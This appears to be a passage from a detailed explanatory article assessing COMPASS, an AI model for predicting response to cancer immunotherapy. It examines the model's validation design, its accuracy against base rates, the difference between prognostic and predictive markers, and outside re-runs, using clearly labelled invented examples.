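Setting aside a random tenth of all the patients for testing would be simpler, but it would make the test too easy. Patients in one cohort usually share a laboratory, a sequencing method and a treatment plan. If one laboratory's samples have unusually high readings for certain genes, and most of its patients responded, a model can learn to use those readings to predict response. It would then do well on other patients from that laboratory and badly everywhere else.

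ImmuneCells.Sig, a set of genes meant to predict response in melanoma, appeared to work in several groups of patients, but *Inconsistent prediction capability of ImmuneCells.Sig across different RNA-seq datasets* showed that its reported error rates came from models trained on the same patients they were predicting. When its critics trained a model on one group and tested it on the other three, the AUC was mostly around 0.5, no better than guessing. Amelia, Piyawajanusorn and Ballester (2025), in *Deconstructing biomarker generalisation failure in anti-pd1 cancer immunotherapy response*, describe such failures as the usual outcome for gene signatures of response to PD-1 drugs.

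Leaving out one patient at a time for testing isn't strict enough either. When Liang and colleagues retrained an older method, NetBio, this way on a small cohort, it scored a perfect 1.00 on accuracy, F1 and AUC, which they attributed to overfitting.

COMPASS's developers therefore chose a demanding design, but information about a left-out cohort can still reach the model indirectly. Researchers have studied some of these cohorts for years, and their findings have shaped which genes and pathways the field considers important. For example, a 2018 paper by Mariathasan and colleagues linked TGF-beta to treatment failure in the 298-patient bladder cancer cohort, known as IMvigor210. COMPASS includes TGF-beta signalling as one of its concepts, possibly in part because of those patients' outcomes, even though the model has no access to the outcomes when its developers leave out IMvigor210. Only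 tests on patients from outside the 16 cohorts can rule out this indirect influence, and Liang and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried three such cohorts.

A smaller concern is that the developers may have picked the linear and partial fine-tuning modes by their scores in this test, which would make those scores slightly too high. The best rival was also picked by its score, from 22 candidates, so its score is probably inflated by at least as much.

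### The 22 rival methods

COMPASS outperformed 22 established models, according to *Towards Precision Oncology*, a review of cancer diagnostics. Hashim and colleagues describe 22 methods that come with the COMPASS software, presumably the same ones. Nearly all of them turn gene activity into a single score, in one of several ways:

| Kind of method | Examples |
|---|---|
| Activity of the drug targets' genes | PD-1, PD-L1 or CTLA-4 alone, or all three combined |
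| Average of a gene set | Killer T cells, exhausted T cells, macrophages, fibroblasts |
| Comparison of gene pairs | IMPRES, which compares 15 pairs of immune genes |
| Rank of a gene set among all genes | The 18-gene T-cell-inflamed profile |
| Main pattern of variation in a gene set | A score from 12 chemokines, signals that attract immune cells |
| Composite score | TIDE |
| Gene network | NetBio, which uses 200 genes closely connected to the drug targets |

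When data come from many laboratories, it matters whether a score averages genes or ranks them, because an average rises if a laboratory's equipment gives higher readings for those genes, while a rank changes only if their readings shift relative to those of other genes in the sample. Kang and colleagues recalculated nine published scores by rank. Four predicted response better than before, three about as well and two worse.

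The software documentation on PyPI suggests turning the scores into predictions with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of them into a probability. A rival method of this kind has only a handful of adjustable numbers, so it is hard to overfit, but it can't learn that a gene's significance differs between inflamed tumours and immune deserts.

These rival methods are fairly weak predictors. Kang and colleagues had tested 48 gene-activity scores, including several of the 22, on 15 sets of patients sampled before treatment. The two best, TIDE and a score based on two cell-killing genes, distinguished responders from non-responders in only five of the 15 sets. IMPRES and three others failed in all 15. No score worked in four of the sets, which Kang and colleagues attribute to small numbers and to differences between tumours.

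Many of the older scores also came from research on melanoma, and Kang and colleagues found that scores designed for one cancer generally did best in that cancer. An average over seven cancers therefore favours a model built for all of them. That is an advantage for COMPASS if a hospital wants one test for everybody, but the average doesn't show whether COMPASS beats the melanoma scores in melanoma, which a melanoma specialist would want to know.

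The 22 methods that COMPASS outperformed all use gene activity. One uses the activity of the PD-L1 gene, but none is the stained-tissue PD-L1 test, the mutation count or the test for microsatellite instability. The comparison therefore shows that COMPASS makes better use of RNA data than earlier methods did, but not how much it would add to the tests doctors already order.

### The headline gains

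COMPASS outperformed the second-best methods in the leave-one-cohort-out test by 8.5 percent in average accuracy, 15.7 percent in the area under the precision-recall curve and 12.3 percent in the Matthews correlation coefficient, according to Consultant360.

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* measures how closely yes-or-no predictions agree with the actual outcomes. It uses all four kinds of result: responders the test finds (TP) or misses (FN), and non-responders it rules out (TN) or wrongly selects (FP).

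MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect test scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a test that is always wrong scores −1. A test that finds 15 of 25 responders and correctly rules out 55 of 75 non-responders has a coefficient of 0.30, because the top of the fraction is 15 × 55 − 20 × 10 = 625 and the bottom is about 2,065. If a test predicts "no response" for everyone, the top and bottom are both zero, and the score is 0 by convention.

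It's unclear whether the three gains are percentage points or relative increases. Suppose the second-best method was right for 65 percent of patients. A gain of 8.5 percentage points would put COMPASS at 73.5 percent, while a relative gain of 8.5 percent would put it at 70.5 percent. The ambiguity matters more for the other two measures, because their starting values are usually lower. The runner-up scores below are invented:

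| Measure | Reported gain | Runner-up | COMPASS if points | COMPASS if relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.5% | 65% | 73.5% | 70.5% |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 15.7% | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Matthews correlation | 12.3% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Neither Consultant360 nor the university's release settles the question. Harvard Medical School's *Tool could eventually identify which patients will benefit most* says that COMPASS "outperformed the best existing approaches by 8.5 percent". The full release on ecancer repeats that figure but later gives it as "nearly 10 percent on average". Neither version states the accuracy of COMPASS or of the next-best approach.

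The Matthews figure is weak evidence that the gains are in percentage points. When a test starts from a low Matthews correlation, classifying another five or six patients in every hundred correctly usually raises the coefficient by much more than an eighth of its value. The evidence is weak because the runner-up in accuracy may not be the runner-up in Matthews correlation.

### What a constant guess would score

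Predicting "no response" for all 1,133 patients would have been right for 787 of them, or 69.5 percent. This base rate is the baseline for judging any accuracy figure for these patients. An accuracy of 70 percent would be only half a point better than a rule that ignores the tumour and finds no responders.

Hashim and colleagues saw the same effect in their eight cohorts. They trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on a condensed version of the gene data. It averaged 66.5 percent accuracy on left-out cohorts but had an F1 of about 0.01, so it found almost no responders. The best of the 22 older scores reached 65.6 percent accuracy on those cohorts.

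If the runner-up was less accurate than a constant guess, part of COMPASS's 8.5 percent gain in accuracy only brought it up to the level of that guess. The gains on the Matthews correlation and the precision-recall measure are better evidence, because a constant guess scores zero on the first and only the share of responders on the second. COMPASS could not have improved on both just by predicting "no response" more often, so it must have ranked and selected responders better than its rivals did.

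Subtracting 69.5 percent from COMPASS's average accuracy would still be a mistake. The 69.5 percent pools all patients, whereas the developers averaged accuracy over cohorts, giving each cohort equal weight. The bladder cancer cohort holds 26 percent of the patients but has a sixteenth of the weight in that average, the same as a cohort of 18 patients.

Two hypothetical cohorts show how much this can matter. In the large one, 60 of 300 patients respond, and in the small one, 15 of 30 do.

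| | "No" for everyone | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Large cohort | 240 of 300 (80%) | 234 of 300 (78%) |
| Small cohort | 15 of 30 (50%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Pooled | 255 of 330 (77%) | 255 of 330 (77%) |
| Average of the two cohorts | 65% | 74% |

The model is no more accurate than always guessing the same outcome when accuracy is calculated across all patients, but it is nine percentage points more accurate when accuracy is averaged across cohorts. Both calculations are correct, and averaging across cohorts prevents one big trial from dominating the result. But the average accuracy has to be compared with the average of the 16 cohorts' base rates, which could be well above or below 69.5 percent.

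### The smallest cohorts

Hashim and colleagues note that COMPASS was right for only about 65 percent of patients in cohorts of fewer than 20, a figure they take from the developers' 2025 preprint. The figure may differ in the peer-reviewed version.

This may be because the small cohorts have unusual cancers or treatments that the other cohorts barely cover. A shortage of training data is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers leave out a small cohort, they can still fine-tune on nearly all the patients, far more than when they leave out the bladder cancer patients.

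Chance also has a large effect on accuracy in small cohorts. In a cohort of 18, one patient changes the accuracy by almost six percentage points. If the model is right about 12 of the 18, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 84 percent, so the model could be useless or very good. Averaging several small cohorts narrows the range, but each still counts as much toward the headline accuracy as a cohort with hundreds of patients.

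### Training on one cohort and predicting another

In a harder test, the developers trained the model on a single cohort and used it to predict outcomes in another. The 16 cohorts form 240 such pairs, counting each direction separately. The developers counted a test as successful if the model's accuracy was above a reference accuracy for the cohort being predicted.

| Method | Successful transfers | Share of 240 |
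|---|---|---|
| COMPASS, linear mode | 163 | 68% |
| COMPASS, partial mode | 155 | 65% |
| Best earlier method | 130 | 54% |

The linear mode probably did slightly better here because it changes the fewest weights and many of the cohorts have only a few dozen patients. The older scores have even fewer numbers to adjust, so such small training sets should favour them. COMPASS's lead of 33 transfers therefore suggests that the pretrained network contains useful information about tumours before any training on treated patients.

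Consultant360 mentions a reference accuracy but doesn't define it, so it is unclear how impressive the 163 successes are. If the reference is the target cohort's base rate, guessing the same outcome for every patient could match it but never beat it, and success in two thirds of the pairs is a good result. If it is lower, such as 50 percent, a model could succeed by calling most patients non-responders.

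The count also gives a narrow success the same weight as a large one. In a cohort of 26, one more correct prediction than the reference is enough to qualify. The 240 results are not independent, since each cohort is the target 15 times. Five cohorts with easily predicted outcomes could supply 75 of the successes. Even the linear mode failed in 77 pairs, which is a reason for caution at any hospital that plans to fine-tune COMPASS on one small group and use it on another.

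### New cancers, drugs and combinations

The developers also tested COMPASS on whole categories of patients left out of its training data. When they removed every lung adenocarcinoma cohort from the fine-tuning data, COMPASS predicted those patients' responses with 76.5 percent accuracy. After training on patients who had received PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs, it was 70.8 percent accurate for patients on CTLA-4 drugs. After training on patients who had received a single drug, it was 85.3 percent accurate for patients on combinations.

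Consultant360 gives no response rates for these three groups, so the base rates are unknown. Rates from other trials give a rough idea of what they might be. If the groups responded at the rates that *Tumor matrix remodeling and novel immunotherapies* gives for lung cancer and for melanoma on one drug or a combination, the comparison would look like this:

| Left-out group | COMPASS | Assumed response rate | Best constant guess |
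|---|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 76.5% | 20% | 80% ("no") |
| CTLA-4 drugs | 70.8% | 30–40% | 60–70% ("no") |
| Combinations | 85.3% | Just over half | Just over 50% ("yes") |

On these assumptions, the model's accuracy in the lung result is lower than if it had predicted no response for every patient. The model could still be useful, because one that found 12 of 20 responders and ruled out 64 or 65 of 80 non-responders would have about the same accuracy. But so would a model that found hardly any responders. The CTLA-4 result would be somewhere between barely and clearly better than predicting the same outcome for every patient.

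The combination result would be by far the strongest. It's also the least expected, because COMPASS has no information about the drug and learned from patients with a lower response rate, so one would expect it to label too many patients on combinations as non-responders. If it really was right for 85 percent of a group in which about half responded, then the gene activity that predicts response to one drug also predicts response to two. If the 85 percent is a simple share of patients, the group could be as small as 34, with 29 correct predictions, and the confidence interval would then run from 70 to 94 percent.

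Lung cancer was "unseen" in these tests only in the sense that COMPASS had not been trained on lung cancer patients with known responses. It had processed many lung adenocarcinomas in pretraining, because the Cancer Genome Atlas includes them. The result is weak evidence of how well COMPASS would predict responses in cancers that were also missing from the pretraining data.

The university's release adds that COMPASS kept its lead across sequencing platforms and biopsy sites, but provides no figures for either.

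### The limits of looking back

Every patient in these retrospective cohorts had received a checkpoint inhibitor, so the developers could check the model's predictions of non-response as well as response. In clinical use, if doctors withheld the drug because of a prediction, they could not find out whether the patient would have responded.

The cohorts included only patients whose doctors had judged them suitable for treatment and whose biopsies had yielded enough tissue for RNA sequencing. Patients who are frail, or whose tumours are hard to reach, are probably rarer in such data than in an ordinary clinic.

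The developers name bulk sequencing as a limitation. If two tumours of the same type differ only in where their T cells are, COMPASS has to give both the same score, no matter how many patients it is trained on.

The developers also could not fully adjust for age, sex and tumour stage, because the cohorts recorded these inconsistently. Without that adjustment, a gene-activity score can simply reflect something the doctor already knows, such as the stage. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with less advanced cancer respond, compared with 20 of 100 with more advanced cancer, and a model has learned only to tell the two stages apart. Its AUC would be 0.62, about as good as a PD-L1 test, yet the doctor would learn nothing that isn't in the patient's file. To rule this out, the developers would need to show that COMPASS still separates responders from non-responders among patients at the same stage, but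 the data may not allow this for many of the 1,133 patients.

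## Survival differences and what they can prove

COMPASS's developers also compared survival, because a smaller tumour matters to patients mainly if they live longer. They used a phase 2 study of atezolizumab that they had left out of the fine-tuning data. Its patients had urothelial carcinoma, the most common kind of bladder cancer, that had spread. The study's description fits the IMvigor210 cohort. After a year, 86 percent of the patients whom COMPASS classified as responders were alive, compared with 40 percent of those it classified as non-responders, according to Consultant360.

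This gap is large, and it is a partly independent check on the model because COMPASS was trained on tumour shrinkage, not survival. Death is also a more definite outcome than a measurement on a scan. But every patient in the study received atezolizumab, so the result can't show how long any of them would have lived on another treatment.

### What a hazard ratio of 4.7 means

Researchers usually summarise a survival difference as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the death rate at a given time among patients still alive, and the ratio divides one group's hazard by the other's. Predicted non-responders had a hazard ratio of 4.7 relative to predicted responders. If 1% of the predicted responders alive at the start of a month died during it, about 4.7% of the predicted non-responders alive at the start would die.

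A ratio of 4.7 doesn't mean that one group lives 4.7 times as long. If the ratio stays constant over time, it links the two groups' survival like this:

survival of predicted non-responders = (survival of predicted responders)^4.7

After a year, 86 percent of predicted responders were alive, so the formula gives 0.86^4.7, or 49 percent, for predicted non-responders. The actual figure was 40 percent, which suggests that the gap between the groups was widest in the first year and narrowed later, although chance could also explain the lower figure.

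Consultant360 prints the P value for the comparison as 1.7 × 10⁷, but a probability can't exceed 1. The exponent is evidently missing its minus sign. A P value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ would make chance a very unlikely explanation for the whole gap. Working back from it gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 2.6 to 8.4 for the hazard ratio.

### The comparison with mutational burden and PD-L1

Kasianov, writing before the paper was peer reviewed, reported hazard ratios of 1.7 for tumour mutational burden and 1.5 for PD-L1 in the same trial. On those figures, COMPASS separates patients far better than either marker. However, neither Kasianov nor Consultant360 gives the group sizes or the cut-offs that defined the groups, and Kasianov doesn't specify whether "PD-L1" means the stained-tissue test or the gene's activity.

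Group size matters because a marker that picks out a few exceptional patients can have a much higher hazard ratio than one that divides patients in half. An invented score, with 100 patients in each quarter, shows the effect:

| Patients ranked by score | Alive after one year |
|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 86% |
| Second quarter | 50% |
| Third quarter | 40% |
| Lowest quarter | 30% |

For the same patients and scores, the hazard ratio depends on where researchers set the cutoff. Comparing the highest-scoring quarter with everyone else gives survival of 86 against 40 percent, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 6.1 over that year. Comparing the top half with the bottom half gives 68 against 35 percent, or a ratio of about 2.7.

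COMPASS's predicted responders were almost certainly a minority. They could have made up half the cohort only if 63 percent of all patients survived the first year. *Immune checkpoint inhibitors as a real hope in advanced urothelial carcinoma* reports one-year survival of only 37 percent among the 310 IMvigor210 patients who had already had chemotherapy. The cohort in the COMPASS test must have included other patients, because even its predicted non-responders had a slightly higher survival rate. IMvigor210 also enrolled patients receiving their first treatment, according to *Deciphering transcriptomic determinants of the divergent link between PD-L1 and immunotherapy efficacy*. Predicted responders would make up about 22 percent of this mixed group if half of it survived a year, and about 11 percent if 45 percent did.

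Splitting patients at the median mutational burden, which is common, would therefore put that marker at a disadvantage. The comparison with PD-L1 may be fairer, because a high PD-L1 cut-off also selects a minority of patients. Among the 310 previously treated patients, one-year survival was 50 percent in those with the most PD-L1, well below the 86 percent for COMPASS. But the PD-L1 figure excludes patients on their first treatment, who may have longer to live and could account for some of COMPASS's advantage. A fair comparison would rank the same patients by each marker and take an equal number from the top of each list.

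### Predictive and prognostic markers

Even a fair comparison of that kind would leave the larger problem of telling a prognostic marker from a predictive one. A prognostic marker shows who does better whatever the treatment, while a predictive marker shows who gains from a given treatment compared with another. In lung cancer, a mutation in the EGFR gene is a predictive marker. In a trial described in *Identification of biomarker‐by‐treatment interactions in randomized clinical trials with survival outcomes*, patients with the mutation went much longer without their cancer growing on the drug gefitinib than on chemotherapy, while patients without the mutation did worse on gefitinib.

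COMPASS's survival result fits either kind of marker. In the table below, the atezolizumab figures are the reported ones and the chemotherapy figures are invented:

| Alive after one year | Predicted responders | Predicted non-responders |
|---|---|---|
| **If COMPASS is predictive** | | |
| Atezolizumab | 86% | 40% |
| Chemotherapy | 40% | 40% |
| Gain from atezolizumab | 46 points | None |
| **If COMPASS is only prognostic** | | |
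| Atezolizumab | 86% | 40% |
| Chemotherapy | 76% | 30% |
| Gain from atezolizumab | 10 points | 10 points |

In the predictive case, a doctor could spare predicted non-responders the drug without reducing their survival. In the prognostic case, withholding it would lead to ten more deaths per hundred of these patients within a year. A study in which everyone takes atezolizumab provides only the atezolizumab rows, which are the same in both cases, and enrolling more patients would only make those figures more precise. If chemotherapy survival were instead 86 percent for predicted responders and 20 percent for predicted non-responders, the drug would help only the predicted non-responders, and the atezolizumab rows would still be the same.

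The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group warns in *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016) that researchers generally cannot tell prognostic from predictive biomarkers by studying only patients who received one therapy. It adds that such a study can make a predictive marker look useless. This happens when patients with the marker do badly on standard treatment, but a new drug raises their survival to match other patients'. Survival among people on the new drug is then the same with or without the marker, even though the marker identifies the patients who need the drug.

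COMPASS's developers acknowledge this limit. According to Consultant360, they say they could not separate predictive from prognostic effects because they had no comparison groups on other treatments. The university's release is less careful, and ecancer's version says that COMPASS could help doctors decide who "would benefit most", which is a claim about a predictive marker.

Tumours rarely shrink by 30 percent without treatment, so most patients who responded to atezolizumab must have responded because of it. If COMPASS identifies these patients, it is predicting more than the natural course of the disease. But doctors usually have to choose between atezolizumab and another drug. Novacescu, Musta and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, point out that patients with a better outlook also respond more often to chemotherapy,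 so COMPASS may partly be identifying people who would do well on either treatment.

### PD-L1 in the IMvigor211 trial

PD-L1 once looked predictive in bladder cancer for the same reason that COMPASS does now. In the previously treated part of IMvigor210, 28 percent of patients with high PD-L1 responded to atezolizumab, compared with 16 percent of all patients, and those with high PD-L1 also survived longer. IMvigor211, funded by Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, then randomly assigned 931 patients to atezolizumab or chemotherapy after platinum-based chemotherapy had failed. The investigators tested survival first in the 234 patients with high PD-L1, in whom they expected the drug to work best.

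The ASCO Post's *No Survival Benefit for Atezolizumab in PD-L1–Positive Urothelial Cancer* gives the results for those patients:

| Patients with high PD-L1 | Atezolizumab | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 116 | 118 |
| Median survival | 11.1 months | 10.6 months |
| Response rate | 23% | 22% |
| Median length of response | 15.9 months | 8.3 months |
| Median time to growth or death | 2.4 months | 4.2 months |

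The hazard ratio for death, which compares two treatments, was 0.87, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.21. A value below 1 favours atezolizumab, but the interval includes 1, so the result is also compatible with no benefit.

In the whole trial, median survival was 8.6 months on atezolizumab and 8.0 months on chemotherapy. In both arms, the median for patients with high PD-L1 was about two and a half months longer. Because the gap also appeared on chemotherapy, it doesn't show that PD-L1 identifies the patients whom atezolizumab helps, though the atezolizumab arm alone could have suggested that. Thomas Powles, who led the trial, called PD-L1 "a classic prognostic, not predictive, biomarker", as reported in MDedge's *Emerging data help inform immunotherapy for urothelial cancer* (2018).

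The investigators also combined the activity of three genes, those for interferon gamma, PD-L1 and a protein that attracts immune cells, into a score for T-cell activity. Patients with high scores did better on both treatments (Goldberg 2018, *Atezolizumab vs. Chemotherapy in Platinum-treated Locally Advanced or Metastatic Urothelial Carcinoma*). COMPASS uses far more genes, but it also measures T-cell activity, so part of its survival gap is probably prognostic too.

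By contrast, the hazard ratio for atezolizumab against chemotherapy was 0.68 among patients with mutational burden at or above the median and 1.00 among those below it. Mutational burden may therefore help in choosing a treatment, even though its hazard ratio among treated patients in the COMPASS comparison was only 1.7. A marker with a much larger ratio could be no help in that choice if the ratio is just as large among patients on chemotherapy.

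A later update on IMvigor211, *Atezolizumab versus chemotherapy in patients*, found that 23 percent of all patients on atezolizumab were alive after two years, compared with 13 percent on chemotherapy. Some patients evidently benefited a good deal from the drug, but high PD-L1 was a poor way to identify them.

### Signs that gene activity can be predictive

Other randomised trials give more reason for optimism about COMPASS. In IMvigor130, patients with advanced bladder cancer received atezolizumab, chemotherapy or both as their first treatment. In *Tumor, immune, and stromal characteristics associated with clinical outcomes with atezolizumab*, Galsky, Banchereau and colleagues scored tumours for genes that fibroblasts switch on in response to TGF-beta. The quarter of patients with the highest scores died at a higher rate on atezolizumab alone than on chemotherapy, with a hazard ratio of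 1.92 (confidence interval 1.24 to 2.99). Among all patients with usable samples, the hazard ratio was 0.91. TGF-beta signalling is one of COMPASS's concepts, so if the model measures it well, its predictions should contain some information about which treatment is better. However, these were exploratory results from an interim analysis.

A larger study, *Molecular heterogeneity in urothelial carcinoma and determinants of clinical benefit* (2024), pooled gene activity from 2,803 patients in four randomised trials of atezolizumab. It divides their tumours into four types and reports that atezolizumab prolonged survival, compared with standard care, in two of them, "immune" and "basal". Inside Precision Medicine explains that high PD-L1 went with longer survival on any treatment in immune tumours, but only on atezolizumab in basal tumours. COMPASS might detect this difference, which a single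 PD-L1 cut-off would miss. The researchers identified the four types in the same patients they used to compare treatments, so the pattern needs confirmation in other patients.

Lung cancer trials provide similar evidence. *Analysis of PD1, LAG3, TIGIT, and TIM3 expression in human lung adenocarcinoma* tests a 25-gene score for T-cell exhaustion in two trials that compared atezolizumab with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. On atezolizumab, patients with low exhaustion went longer before their cancer grew (hazard ratio 0.73, P = 0.003). On docetaxel they had no such advantage (1.13, P = 0.274). Working back from the P values suggests that the two ratios differ by more than chance would explain. This check is needed because a significant result in only one arm doesn't by itself prove a difference between the arms.

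### How to test COMPASS in both arms of a trial

Researchers could settle the question for COMPASS by running it on stored tumour samples from both arms of a randomised trial. They would then test for a treatment-by-marker interaction, meaning that the effect of the drug differs between predicted responders and predicted non-responders. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* describes the usual statistical model:

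hazard = *h*₀ × exp(*b*₁*D* + *b*₂*N* + *b*₃*DN*)

Here *h*₀ is the hazard of a predicted responder on chemotherapy. *D* is 1 for a patient on the checkpoint inhibitor and 0 for one on chemotherapy, and *N* is 1 for a predicted non-responder and 0 for a predicted responder. Each coefficient becomes a hazard ratio when it is the exponent of *e*:

- exp(*b*₁) is the effect of the drug, compared with chemotherapy, in predicted responders.
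- exp(*b*₂) compares predicted non-responders with predicted responders on chemotherapy. It is the prognostic part.
- exp(*b*₃) is the drug's hazard ratio in predicted non-responders divided by its hazard ratio in predicted responders. It is the predictive part, and a value of 1 means no interaction.

Every patient in IMvigor210 took the drug, so *D* is always 1, and comparing the two groups gives only the product exp(*b*₂) × exp(*b*₃), which is 4.7. That product could be 4.7 × 1 if the marker is purely prognostic, 1 × 4.7 if it is purely predictive, or a mixture such as 2 × 2.35. Comparing the same two groups in a chemotherapy arm would give exp(*b*₂) separately.

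The published IMvigor211 figures allow a rough version of this test for the older markers. MDedge's conference report includes the results for patients with low PD-L1, although Novacescu and colleagues say the investigators did not report them and therefore consider the test impossible for PD-L1.

| Marker | Drug's hazard ratio, high marker | Drug's hazard ratio, low marker | Low divided by high (95% interval) |
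|---|---|---|---|
| PD-L1 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.97 (0.67–1.40) |
| Mutational burden | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.47 (0.99–2.20) |

A marker that identifies the patients atezolizumab helps most should have a value above 1 in the last column. PD-L1 shows no sign of this, but its interval is too wide to rule out a moderate effect. The interaction for mutational burden falls just short of conventional significance (P = 0.06).

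Those wide intervals come from a trial of 931 people, and a test of COMPASS would face the same difficulty. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many patients as detecting a treatment effect of the same size, according to Novacescu and colleagues. If a marker splits a trial in half, each half gives an estimate of the drug's effect with twice the variance of the whole trial's estimate, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. If only a fifth of patients are predicted responders, it takes more than six times as many patients. Missing samples reduce the numbers further. In IMvigor130, Galsky and colleagues had usable samples from 851 of 1,200 patients.

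Pooling trials would help, and much of the data already exists. The European Genome-phenome Archive's *Bladder cancer subtyping study across 4 atezo clinical trials* lists RNA sequencing for all 2,803 patients. The two lung cancer trials add 439 patients on atezolizumab and 452 on docetaxel, according to *High-resolution single-cell atlas reveals diversity and plasticity of tissue-resident neutrophils*. Roche helped develop COMPASS, so access to the company's trial data should not be the main obstacle.

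The researchers would have to choose one version of COMPASS and one cut-off before seeing any outcomes, since trying several and reporting the best could produce an interaction by chance. *Prediction of benefit from docetaxel chemotherapy for HR-positive breast cancer*, a recent study, shows how to do this with old samples. The laboratory measured a gene score in RNA left over from a completed trial without knowing the patients' treatments or outcomes, and separate statisticians wrote and carried out the analysis plan. Novacescu and colleagues regard such a study as strong evidence only if a second trial confirms the result.

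A significant interaction would still not justify refusing anyone the drug. Predicted responders might gain a lot and predicted non-responders a little, and both groups should then get the drug unless its side effects outweigh the smaller gain. Without an interaction, predicted non-responders could even benefit more. Suppose atezolizumab lowers the death rate by a quarter in both groups. If one-year survival on the drug is 86 percent for predicted responders and 40 percent for predicted non-responders, it would be 82 and 29 percent on chemotherapy. The drug would therefore keep four more of every hundred predicted responders alive at one year, and eleven more of every hundred predicted non-responders.

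## Outside re-runs and benchmarks

Two research groups outside Zitnik's laboratory published tests of COMPASS in April 2026, three months before the developers' paper appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Both cite the 2025 preprint and used model files that the developers had already released. Hashim and colleagues at the University of York fine-tuned the pretrained network again on half of the developers' cohorts, and it ranked patients better than any of the older gene-activity scores. When Liang and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Sydney ran ready-made versions on patients the developers had not used, COMPASS did no better than guessing.

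### The York re-run

Hashim and colleagues repeated the leave-one-cohort-out test on eight of the 16 cohorts, with 900 patients in total. They had trouble getting the other eight because the developers had listed the original studies instead of supplying the data. They kept the developers' default settings and fine-tuned the model in partial mode. Because training involves random choices, they ran the test four times and averaged the results.

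| Method | AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | 0.710 | 63.1% | 0.467 |
| T-cell-inflamed profile | 0.628 | 57.3% | 0.483 |
| 12-chemokine score | 0.619 | 57.7% | 0.482 |
| Interferon-gamma score | 0.620 | 65.6% | 0.389 |
| Random forest on condensed gene data | 0.556 | 66.5% | 0.010 |

The AUC of 0.710 is the best outside evidence in COMPASS's favour. None of the 22 older scores came within eight points of it. Each figure is an average over cohorts that each contained only one type of cancer, so differences in response rates between cancers could not have raised it. COMPASS must have distinguished between tumours of the same type.

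The developers had reported an accuracy gain of 8.5 percent over the next-best method, but in York two of the older scores and the random forest were more accurate than COMPASS. The random forest's accuracy was 66.5 percent, roughly what guessing "no response" for every patient would score on these cohorts. COMPASS was less accurate than that guess too. Two older scores also had a slightly higher F1, though the difference is smaller than the variation between COMPASS's own runs.

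Part of the shortfall may come from the smaller training set. With the bladder cancer cohort left out, York had 602 patients for fine-tuning, compared with 835 in the developers' test. A release of the *COMPASS* package on PyPI now links to a dataset of all 1,133 patients, so other groups should be able to repeat the test on the full 16 cohorts.

Hashim and colleagues also left out one type of cancer at a time, and COMPASS's advantage in ranking nearly disappeared. Its AUC was 0.677, compared with 0.661 for an older score that averages the activity of T-cell and interferon genes. Bladder, kidney and stomach cancer had one cohort each, so for them this test was the same as leaving out the cohort. Predicting response in melanoma was harder than before, because the model had to learn from 590 patients with other cancers. Melanoma also had less weight in the average, since it supplies five of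 the eight cohorts but only one of the four cancer types. The lower AUC therefore probably means that COMPASS ranked patients with the other three cancers less well than melanoma patients. This result is more worrying than the accuracy figure because COMPASS's developers present it as a pan-cancer model.

COMPASS did better when the researchers left out one kind of treatment at a time. Its AUC was 0.745, nine points above the best older score. This test is less strict, though, because patients from the same cohort can be in both the training and test data. The Gide melanoma cohort, for example, included patients on a PD-1 drug alone and patients on a combination. A model tested on the second group may already have been trained on the first, whose samples went through the same laboratory.

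### Why better ranking need not mean better classification

AUC measures only the order of the scores, while accuracy and F1 also depend on where the cut-off falls. Suppose ten patients, three of them responders, receive these scores:

| Outcome | Scores |
|---|---|
| Responders | 0.90, 0.80, 0.62 |
| Non-responders | 0.75, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 |

The responder has the higher score in 20 of the 21 pairs, so the AUC is 0.95. Yet with a cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts that seven patients will respond, but four of them don't. Its accuracy is 60 percent, while predicting "no response" for every patient would be 70 percent accurate. If the doctor raises the cut-off to 0.61, accuracy rises to 90 percent without changing any scores.

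A model learns its scale of probabilities from the cohorts in its training data. If a new laboratory's equipment gives somewhat different readings, or fewer patients in the new cohort respond, most of the scores may be too high by a similar amount. The patients' ranking then hardly changes, but the cut-off is in the wrong place.

The York figures fit this explanation. COMPASS averaged 48 percent precision and 57 percent recall. If about a third of the patients responded, as the random forest's accuracy suggests, COMPASS must have classified roughly 40 percent of all patients as responders. It would have classified even more as responders at the cut-off of about 0.3 that Zitnik Lab suggests for finding more of them.

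Accuracy also varied more than AUC between the four runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 5.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for AUC. In the four largest cohorts, recall averaged 62 percent, with an interval of plus or minus 15 points. Two hospitals that fine-tuned COMPASS on identical data could therefore identify quite different shares of their responders. These intervals cover only the randomness of training and would be wider if they also accounted for the limited number of patients.

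A hospital could choose its own cut-off using past patients whose outcomes it knows. That is much easier than retraining the model, but it works only if the ranking is sound.

### BioCOMPASS

Hashim and colleagues ran COMPASS mainly as a baseline for BioCOMPASS, their own modified version. The main change is treatment gating, which tells the model whether the patient's drugs target PD-1, PD-L1, CTLA-4 or a combination. A small network turns the treatment into 44 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each concept, and the model multiplies each concept score by its number:

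gated score of a concept = original score × gate for that concept and treatment

The invented tumour scored 1.5 for cytotoxic T cells and 1.0 for TGF-beta, with weights of 0.8 and −1.4 and a constant of −0.2. Without gating, its probability of response was 0.40 whatever the drug. If one treatment had gates of 0.9 for the T cells and 0.5 for TGF-beta, the total would be 1.08 − 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.18, which gives a probability of 0.54. Another treatment, with gates of 0.6 and 1.0, would give a total of −0.88 and a probability of 0.29. A doctor could then compare treatments for the same patient, which the original model doesn't allow.

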